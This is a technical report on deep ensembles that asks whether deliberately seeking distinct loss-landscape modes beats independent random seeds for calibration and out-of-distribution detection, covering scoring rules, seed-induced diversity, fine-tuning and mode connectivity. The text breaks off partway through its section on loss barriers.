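# Training for distinct modes versus independent random seeds: which gives better predictive uncertainty in deep networks?

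## What is being compared, and how is uncertainty scored?

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks with the same architecture and training set but different random initial weights. Its prediction is the average of the networks' predicted probabilities, and the spread among those probabilities is a rough sign of how uncertain that prediction is. Researchers use deep ensembles to improve predictive uncertainty, which means both getting probabilities that match how often the prediction is right and getting a warning when an input is unlike the training data. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call the deep ensemble the de facto gold standard, but add that its apparent lead narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

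The usual explanation for the success of ensembles trained from independent random seeds is that separate training runs end in different solutions. If so, a method that deliberately looks for different solutions might do better than one that relies on random seeds to produce them. This report examines whether it does.

### Loss landscapes, modes and seeds

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training data. The loss at every possible setting of the weights forms the loss landscape, a surface with one dimension per weight, often millions of them. Training moves downhill on this surface, which has many low places. The starting point and the order of the training examples help determine which one a run ends in.

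A mode is a low-loss solution that training reaches. A basin is a region of low loss in which the loss does not rise markedly along a straight line between any two solutions.

Here, two modes count as distinct only when their predictions differ. Weights are a poor guide to the number of modes, because reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the predictions. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) therefore reserve the word "mode" for distinct functions. This is the right convention for uncertainty because averaging two copies of the same function just gives that function again.

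A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It fixes every random choice in a training run, which in practice mostly means the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes a typical case, an ensemble of ten networks that predict the outcome of simulated car crashes and differ only in their seeds, which run from 0 to 9.

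### The deep ensemble, step by step

Committees of neural networks go back at least to 1990. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned the idea into a general recipe for uncertainty:

1. Choose the number of members, M (they recommend five), and draw fresh random initial weights for each.
2. Shuffle the full training set separately for each member.
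3. Train every member to the end, with no communication between them.
4. For a new input x, run all M members and average their probabilities for each label y:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

The original recipe also had an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs. Fort and colleagues leave it out, and it is not considered below.

Every member trains on all the data. Bagging, an older technique, instead trains each member on a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that random initialisation plus shuffling was enough.

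In their tests on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, one network had an error rate of 22.2% and a negative log-likelihood (a measure of probability quality, where lower is better) of 0.959. Five networks together reduced these to 19.1% and 0.809. Ten reached 18.7% and 0.789, so the second five added little.

An ensemble of M separately trained networks requires M complete training runs, storage for M sets of weights, and M forward passes for each prediction. Training the networks in parallel saves time but not computation.

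### Two claims that are easy to merge

Independent seeds may already be a form of multi-mode training, since Fort and colleagues found that networks with different initial weights tend to end in different modes. This complicates the question. Suppose five seeds beat one network. That is some support for using several modes, but it gives no reason to think that anyone should go looking for modes deliberately. So there are two questions:

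- **Do several modes beat one?** The comparison is with a single network, or with several solutions from a single basin.
- **Does deliberate multi-mode training beat independent seeds?** Here the comparison is with an ordinary deep ensemble, ideally one that uses the same amount of computation.

A new method can easily pass the easier test and fail the harder one. For a related reason, Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at matched compute, since much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with M times the training compute.

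Deliberate multi-mode training takes three main forms:

- **Collecting modes in one run:** save several solutions along a single training run, in the hope of getting an ensemble for the price of one network.
- **Pushing members apart:** add a term to the training loss that rewards differences between members, in their weights or their predictions.
- **Modelling the region around each mode:** replace each member's single set of weights with a distribution of plausible weights nearby.

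Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced deep ensembles, closed their paper by suggesting that explicitly de-correlating the members' predictions might improve performance further. Gillis and Trappenberg give a theoretical argument for this. They split an ensemble's expected loss into bias, variance and a diversity term that lowers the loss, so more diversity helps if bias and variance stay the same. But they often change, since a training term that makes members disagree can also make them individually worse. Much of the dispute is about which effect is larger.

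### Scoring the probabilities

No single number captures the quality of an uncertainty estimate, and the common ones can rank the same methods differently.

**Accuracy** is the share of inputs for which the model's most probable class is correct. It doesn't measure confidence, so two classifiers that are both right 80% of the time score the same, even if one assigns its answers a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.99.

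**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true label:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a prediction is 0.11 if the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 6.9 if it gives 0.001, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

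**The Brier score** is also a proper scoring rule. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), averaged over classes and inputs. Each squared difference is at most 1, so a single confident error can't raise the Brier score as much as it can raise NLL. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide by the number of classes, which is why their ImageNet scores are around 0.0003. Papers that only sum over classes report much larger scores for the same predictions.

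Both scores combine calibration error with refinement, which is roughly how well the predictions separate inputs that have different outcomes. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) explains that every proper score splits this way. The split dates from 1963 for the Brier score, and later work extended it to proper scores in general (*Rethinking Early Stopping*, 2025). A method can therefore lower its NLL simply by being more accurate, a limitation that *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compared many ensembling methods on image classification and found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy.

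**Expected calibration error (ECE)** tries to isolate calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

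$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

ECE is the easiest of these scores to misread. A useless classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1, whatever the input, has an ECE of zero. The score depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident predictions within one bin can cancel out. ECE also checks only the predicted class, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) notes, so the other probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting it. Ashukha and colleagues point out that the estimate is biased, and that the bias may differ between models. A small difference in ECE between two methods is therefore weak evidence.

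**Temperature scaling** corrects a classifier's probabilities rather than scoring them. The classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax, with T chosen to give the lowest NLL on held-out data. A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. Accuracy doesn't change because the classes stay in the same order.

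Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). That result is from 2017, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that newer networks are often better calibrated before any scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) still uses temperature scaling as a baseline, because differences in overall confidence can mask other differences between models. For the same reason, a fair comparison of ensembles starts by fitting the best temperature for each method. Temperature scaling can't lower a network's confidence specifically on unfamiliar inputs, because T is fitted to familiar data and is the same for every input.

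### Scoring the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses a test set that mixes ordinary inputs with inputs unlike the training data, such as photographs of house numbers given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. The detector gives each input an uncertainty score and flags inputs that score above a threshold. For an ensemble, the score might be the entropy of the averaged prediction or the amount of disagreement between members.

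**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) interprets it as the probability that a random ordinary input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector can score well even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

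**FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ordinary inputs; lower is better. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both metrics as standard in work on images.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 is enough alone, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use and FPR95 covers only one threshold. They mostly rank detectors the same way, but in *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical records, two detectors have similar AUROCs and one has a clearly better FPR95. Both metrics also depend heavily on the choice of OOD data.

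AUROC can compare models on many OOD tasks because every model is tested on the same ordinary and OOD inputs. Some papers also use it to measure how well a model's confidence identifies its own mistakes. Ashukha and colleagues point out that these scores aren't comparable between models, because each model makes different mistakes, which makes the detection problem different.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the model

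A badly written digit may be halfway between a 1 and a 7, and no amount of further training data will settle which it is. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and more data can reduce it. For example, a network's prediction for a clear image of an unusual style of 7 may be uncertain only because its training set had few such images. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variation can count as either kind, depending on the model and the features it uses.

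For an ensemble, the standard way to separate them uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The left-hand side is the predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty. The mean entropy of the members represents noise in the data. The remaining term, the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, represents uncertainty about the model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to measure how far the members' predictions lie from their average, and it is zero when all members agree.

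The identity is sound, but its interpretation is open to doubt. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) consider a yes-or-no question and a learner who knows nothing, so that every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The learner's uncertainty about the model comes to only 0.19 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), although one would expect it to be at its maximum. It is 0.69 nats for a learner who is sure that the answer is fixed but can't tell which it is. They also note that deep ensembles rarely have more than five to ten members, which makes the estimate coarse. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about such quantities, but adds that they can still be useful for choosing which data to collect.

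The members of a seed ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement comes only from the randomness of training. It misses how their predictions might have changed with a different training set. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated how much this omission matters. They randomly reweighted the training examples many times, trained a group of seeds on each version, and divided the total disagreement into a part from the seeds and a part from the reweighting. The reweighting part was smaller in all four tasks. It was about 11% of the seed part on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles, and 66% on a set of only 900 skin-lesion images. Seeds seem to capture most of the combined uncertainty when data are plentiful and a smaller share when data are scarce.

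*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests ensembles as stand-ins for engineering simulations, warns that when ensemble members have highly correlated solutions, the estimated uncertainty is low even if their shared prediction is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3. The average is 0.6, for an NLL of 0.51. The members' own NLLs are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65, so the ensemble does better than the members' mean but worse than the best member. An ensemble that averages probabilities never has a higher NLL than its members' mean, because the negative logarithm is convex. This holds however the members were produced, so beating that mean doesn't show that deliberately chosen members are better than random ones.

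The predictive entropy is 0.673 nats. The mean entropy of the members is 0.468, which leaves 0.205 for disagreement. Three other pairs show how these quantities can come apart:

| Probability each member gives the true class | Average | NLL of the average | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.673 | 0.468 | 0.205 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
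| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The pair at 0.6 and 0.6 has the same average as the original pair, so the two pairs have the same accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE, and differ only in the entropy split. The members at 0.6 and 0.4 predict different classes, but their disagreement is close to zero because neither is confident.

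If a repulsion term moves the weaker member of the original pair from 0.3 to 0.1, disagreement rises from 0.205 to 0.368 and NLL worsens from 0.51 to 0.69. On a familiar input, this only makes the prediction worse. On an input that belongs to neither class, the extra disagreement helps a detector flag it. The same intervention can therefore improve OOD detection while making the probabilities on familiar inputs worse, so a paper that reports only one of these effects is incomplete.

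## Do different random seeds already reach different modes?

Different random seeds mostly reach different modes when networks are trained from scratch. The main evidence comes from Fort and colleagues, who wanted to explain why deep ensembles often gave better uncertainty estimates than approximate Bayesian methods. Bayesian methods aim for a distribution over all plausible weights, but Fort and colleagues suspected that the practical versions cover only the region around one solution, while each new seed leads to a different solution.

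### Comparing networks by their predictions

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used three networks. SmallCNN and MediumCNN are plain convolutional networks (image classifiers that slide small filters over the picture) and reached test accuracies of 64% and 71%. ResNet20, which has 20 layers and shortcut connections between them, reached 90%. Some experiments used ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 and the 50-layer ResNet50 on ImageNet.

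Fort and colleagues compared the weights of two networks by putting each network's weights into a single vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. To compare predictions, the researchers measured the fraction of images on which the two networks chose different classes. They also mapped the predictions with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar items close together on a flat plot.

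Checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different stages of one run) were similar in weights and predictions. Final solutions from different seeds had almost perpendicular weights, and their predictions differed by about the same amount for every pair. On the t-SNE map, three runs of SmallCNN formed three separate groups.

Low cosine similarity is weak evidence of different modes by itself, because random vectors with many thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, and reordering a network's hidden units can lower the similarity without changing its predictions. The differences in predictions are stronger evidence, and they persist even though curved paths of low loss can join the solutions.

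### Samples from around one solution

Fort and colleagues then looked for different functions near a single trained solution. They generated new networks from it in four ways:

- moving some distance through weight space in a random direction
- applying dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, at prediction time
- drawing each weight independently from a normal distribution, using its mean and standard deviation over the last steps of training (the diagonal Gaussian)
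- drawing the weights jointly, so that they vary along the few main directions in which they moved late in training (the low-rank Gaussian).

Some of these samples lay far from the original solution in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to the original's, and none overlapped with the functions from another seed on the t-SNE map. Gillis and Trappenberg still make the same distinction in their survey, where they attribute differences between modes only to methods that train several full networks.

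### The diversity–accuracy plane

Damaging a network can easily make it disagree with another, so disagreement means little unless the network remains accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted disagreement against accuracy. They measured how often each other network disagreed with one trained reference network, then divided this by that other network's error rate, because a less accurate network has more opportunities to disagree.

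Two idealised curves help to interpret the plot. Let the reference have accuracy a\*, the other network accuracy a, and the task C classes.

The upper limit assumes that the two networks make unrelated mistakes. They then disagree if the reference is wrong and the other right, if the reference is right and the other wrong, or if both are wrong but choose different wrong classes. Once the reference has chosen one of the C − 1 wrong classes, the other network has C − 2 different wrong ones to choose from. Adding up the probabilities gives

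$$d_{\text{upper}} = (1-a^*)\,a + a^*(1-a) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The lower limit assumes that the other network is only a noisy copy. It repeats the reference's answer, except that with probability p it switches to another class at random, so the disagreement is simply p. The copy is right if it keeps a right answer or happens to switch from a wrong answer to the right one:

$$a = a^*(1-p) + \frac{(1-a^*)\,p}{C-1}$$

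Solving for p gives

$$d_{\text{lower}} = p = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{C a^*-1}$$

With ten classes, a reference accuracy of 0.9 and a second network's accuracy of 0.8, the lower limit is 9 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.1125. The upper limit is 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.018 = 0.278. Dividing both by the second network's error rate of 0.2 gives 0.56 and 1.39.

| Accuracy of the second network | Lower limit | Upper limit | Lower limit ÷ error rate | Upper limit ÷ error rate |
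|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.189 | 0 | 1.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.113 | 0.278 | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.367 | 0.75 | 1.22 |

The first row shows why the plane is useful. A network whose mistakes are unrelated to the reference's can disagree with it on 19% of images without losing accuracy, while any disagreement lowers a noisy copy's accuracy.

In the experiments, samples from around one solution became more diverse only as they became less accurate. Independent runs were about as accurate as the reference and much more diverse, so they had a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity than any of the four sampling methods. Their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

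Independent runs still fell short of the upper limit, which Fort and colleagues took as a sign that better methods might exist. This is reasonable, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The limit isn't a strict maximum, because it assumes that the networks' mistakes are unrelated. In the example, unrelated mistakes give 27.8% disagreement, but two networks that never made a mistake on the same image would disagree on 30% of images. More importantly, some images are blurred, ambiguous or mislabelled, so accurate networks will tend to fail on the same ones. No training method can remove that overlap without making the networks worse on other images.

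### Disagreement on corrupted and unfamiliar images

An ensemble's members should disagree most where they are likely to be wrong. To test whether they do, Fort and colleagues drew five networks with each method and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the disagreement term in the entropy split.

Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that fit none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for networks from within a single run, 0.155 for random directions around one solution, 0.087 for the low-rank Gaussian and 0.034 for the diagonal one. They call these figures averages, but their printed formula adds the five members' terms without dividing by five, so the ratios between the methods are safer to use than the values.

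Independent runs also disagreed most on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 types of corruption at five levels of intensity. Their lead over the sampling methods was larger on these corrupted images than on clean ones. Disagreement matters because averaging similar networks does little to reduce overconfidence.

A newer experiment supports this result. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured the same divergence for three methods, including Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and BatchEnsemble. MC dropout averages several predictions from one network with dropout left on. BatchEnsemble gives all members the same weight matrices and lets each member rescale the rows and columns.

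| Method | CIFAR-10 test images | Most severe corruption | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| MC dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The deep ensemble's divergence was 1.7 times that of MC dropout on ordinary images and 2.3 times on SVHN. BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical. Zamyatin and colleagues note that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with wider networks and much longer training, so its failure here may not be general.

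All these comparisons test independent seeds against methods whose members stay near one solution or share most of their weights. They support the claim that several modes are better than one, but they provide almost no evidence on whether deliberate multi-mode training is better than independent seeds, because Fort and colleagues tested only one such method, cyclical sampling. They left explicit decorrelation of the members to future work.

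### Does the starting point or the data order matter more?

Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data order one at a time and found that both made the predictions more diverse, but the initial weights had the dominant effect. The effect of data order grew with the learning rate, because each batch of examples then moves the weights further. With both fixed, runs on a graphics processor (GPU) still produced slightly different predictions, while runs on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning, produced identical ones.

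Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that no source of randomness in training had a dominant effect. For each source, they trained 100 copies of a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, reaching about 90% accuracy. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of images when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.7% when every source varied at once.

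To find the smallest change that had the same effect, they then fixed all the randomness and changed one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, less than a billionth in their example. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the altered network's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the original's. After three epochs, the gap was more than 10 points. By the end of training, the two accuracies were close again, at about 90%, but across 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of images. The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where changing one weight this way produced 0.30% disagreement and using new initial weights produced 0.54%.

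The two studies may be compatible, because Summers and Dinneen used a high peak learning rate, and Fort and colleagues found that data order mattered more under that condition. Recent work on language models also suggests that the effects of different sources of randomness overlap. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report that varying either the initial weights or the data order gives most of the benefit of ensembling. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that small language models with different initial weights disagreed only about 4% more when the data order also varied.

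Members don't need to start far apart, because training is unstable enough at the beginning to separate them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Butterfly Effect* by training two copies of a ResNet20 with the same data order and no other randomness. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large loss barrier, meaning that the loss rose along the straight line between the two final solutions. Reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other did not lower the barrier. The researchers take this as a sign that the functions differ, although they can't rule out that a better matching method would lower the barrier.

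The instability fades quickly. In the same experiment, a change made only 0.5% of the way through training caused a much smaller barrier. Continuing randomness can separate runs later than a single small change can, but here too an early split is better. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained language models that shared the first part of a run and then saw the remaining data in different orders. If b/T is the shared fraction of training, their fitted curve for the loss of disagreement, compared with fully independent runs, is

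$$\text{fraction lost} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Sharing the first 0.5% of training loses about 8% of the disagreement. Sharing half loses about 63%.

### Larger and pretrained networks

Fort and colleagues' networks are small by today's standards, and larger networks trained from different seeds might converge on the same function. Some evidence supports this. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones, so two wide networks would each average away much of what could make them differ. Disagreement between networks fell as width increased, even among fairly small networks trained on MNIST.

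In language models, disagreement between ensemble members declines slowly with model size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far an ensemble's loss falls below the average loss of its members, a gap that is zero if all members agree. The gap shrank in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the model family. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces the gap by only about 17% to 37%. The gap could be several times larger on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, a pattern similar to the image results on unfamiliar inputs.

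They also found that the error shared by all members fell faster than the disagreement. Disagreement would then reflect a growing share of what the models still have to learn, though the exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from vision and language tasks that uncertainty about the model is typically not negligible even with large datasets.

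Models trained from different seeds can become less alike even as each one improves. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, the models' predictions moved sharply apart while each model got better at predicting text. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. Disagreement was greatest on rare words and on content words, such as nouns and verbs.

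These differences can be useful even when each model is large. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens (pieces of text), repeating the data many times. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than their estimate for a single model of unlimited size. This result applies when data is scarce and computation is plentiful, and it is further evidence that several modes are better than one.

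Different seeds produce less varied networks when all members start from the same pretrained network. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on a range of tasks. The table compares some of their results with those of Summers and Dinneen, whose networks started from random weights. The last column is calculated from the upper-limit formula, assuming both networks have the average accuracy.

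| Network and task | Average accuracy | Measured disagreement | Disagreement if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 10.7% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.9% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, SST-2 (sentiment) | 95.7% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 5.2% | 25.4% |
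| RoBERTa-large, RTE (does one text imply another?) | 69.6% | 28.2% | 42.3% |

Disagreement between the networks trained from scratch reached 57% and 43% of the level expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For the fine-tuned networks, it reached only 20% to 31% on the first three language tasks. RTE is an exception, but accuracy there varied widely between seeds, so much of the disagreement probably comes from runs that went badly. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the lower disagreement among fine-tuned networks fits other evidence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Pairs of LoRA models disagreed two to four times less than pairs that continued training all their weights from the same checkpoint.

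Kwok and colleagues likewise found pretrained networks far more stable than randomly initialised ones, although longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning. Larger deliberate changes to the weights could still make fine-tuned networks diverge, but it isn't clear that this improves ensembles. Pairs of ResNets with more dissimilar internal representations made more accurate ensembles, but fine-tuned vision transformers did not show the same trend.

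## Are the modes separate if low-loss paths connect them?

Two trained networks can lie on one continuous path of low loss and still make different predictions, so these paths don't make an ensemble's members redundant. In 2018, two research groups, working separately, found curved paths of low loss between independently trained networks. This overturned an older picture of the loss landscape, in which each solution lay at the bottom of its own valley. That picture was based on straight lines between such networks, along which the loss usually rises very high.

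### How to find a curved path

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random initial weights. For each pair, they fixed the two trained weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$, as the ends of a curve. They then trained a third vector, θ, which determines how the curve bends. One version was a quadratic Bézier curve:

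$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\, w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\, w_2$$

This gives the first network at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. Halfway along, the weights are one quarter $w_1$, one half θ and one quarter $w_2$. Another version used two straight segments that meet at θ.

The training objective is the average loss along the curve:

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,1)}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\phi_\theta(t))\bigr]$$

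Each training step estimates this average from a single random point:

1. Draw t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Build the network with weights $\phi_\theta(t)$ and compute its loss on a batch of training examples.
3. Adjust θ to lower that loss, leaving the two ends alone.

An epoch of this procedure usually takes less than 50% longer than an epoch of ordinary training. The table shows the highest test error that Garipov and colleagues found on each kind of path. VGG-16 is a plain convolutional network, and a Wide ResNet is a ResNet with more channels per layer.

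| Network and dataset | At the ends | Straight line | Bézier curve | Two-segment chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

The worst point on the straight line between the VGG-16 networks did no better than random guessing. Error along the curves stayed close to the error at the ends, except that it more than doubled at one point on the chain between the Wide ResNets. The paths also aren't unique, since two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks ended with bends 29.6 units apart in weight space, when the networks themselves were only 50 units apart.

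Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same conclusion with a method from chemistry. They placed a string of intermediate networks between two solutions and moved each one to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the path, which kept the networks near the point of highest loss from sliding away from it. Where the loss between two neighbours was too high, they inserted another network.

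They applied this to ten solutions for each of many architectures. At the highest point between two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.032, compared with 0.016 at the ends, and the test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The test error rose more for a network with a single convolutional layer, from 21.4% to 23.6%. Wider and especially deeper networks had flatter paths. Some rises were large in relative terms. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the training loss rose sevenfold, from 0.04 to 0.30, which is still small compared with the 4.6 of an untrained network.

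Draxler and colleagues concluded that the solutions lie in one connected region of low loss. They could argue this without searching for a path between every pair of solutions, because a path from A to B and a path from B to C together form a path from A to C. The highest loss on the combined path is the higher of the two paths' peaks.

### Equal loss with different predictions

An ensemble can cover several modes even if all the solutions belong to one connected region, because the loss is an average over examples and many different functions have the same average. Suppose two classifiers each get 10 of 100 images wrong, with no mistakes in common. A path between them could repeatedly correct one of the first classifier's mistakes and introduce one of the second's. Every network on the path would make 10 mistakes, but the two ends would disagree on 20 images.

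The solutions in these experiments did make different mistakes. Draxler and colleagues found that the sets of images two solutions misclassified overlapped by at most 70%, both for the ResNets and the DenseNets (which have even more shortcut connections).

Fort and colleagues then measured how predictions change along such a path. They took two MediumCNN networks trained on CIFAR-10 and built a "low-loss tunnel" between them by starting at points on the straight line connecting them and minimising the training loss from each. They compared every network in the tunnel with the two at its ends. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the tunnel but the predictions changed, so the two modes were different functions even though a low-loss path connected them.

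Garipov and colleagues had already found indirect evidence that networks along a low-loss curve make different predictions. Using a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, they ensembled the network at one end of the curve (t = 0) with a second network further along it. Averaging helps only if the predictions differ, and the ensemble's error began to fall at about t = 0.1. From t = 0.4, it was as low as that of an ensemble of the two ends. This observation also led them to Fast Geometric Ensembling, a method that takes less computation and doesn't need the curve.

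Garipov and colleagues also averaged the predictions of 50 networks spaced along a two-segment chain. The error was 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for the two ends together and 21.01% for three independent networks. The three independent networks are the fairest comparison, because a chain is also defined by three weight vectors (two ends and a bend), and against them, following the path was no better than training another seed. Adjusting the temperature of the networks on the chain lowered the error to 20.7%, but they give no such adjusted figure for the independent networks. The chain also needs 50 forward passes per prediction.

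Some paths between two networks contain only rescaled copies of those networks, so they add no useful new classifiers. Garipov and colleagues describe such a path for convolutional networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and that have no batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. The construction multiplies all the weights by t, and the biases (constants added to each unit's input) in layer i by $t^i$. In a network with n layers, this multiplies every logit by $t^n$, so the predicted class stays the same until t reaches zero. Shrinking one network to zero and then growing the other from zero therefore gives a path with good accuracy everywhere except at the origin. The loss still rises substantially along this path, because the predictions become less confident. High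 accuracy along a path is therefore weak evidence about the loss landscape, and low loss is better evidence.

### The loss barrier

A basin, as defined earlier, depends on straight lines, so a curved path between two solutions doesn't place them in the same basin. The usual measure of separation is the loss barrier, the largest rise on the straight line above the interpolated loss of its ends:

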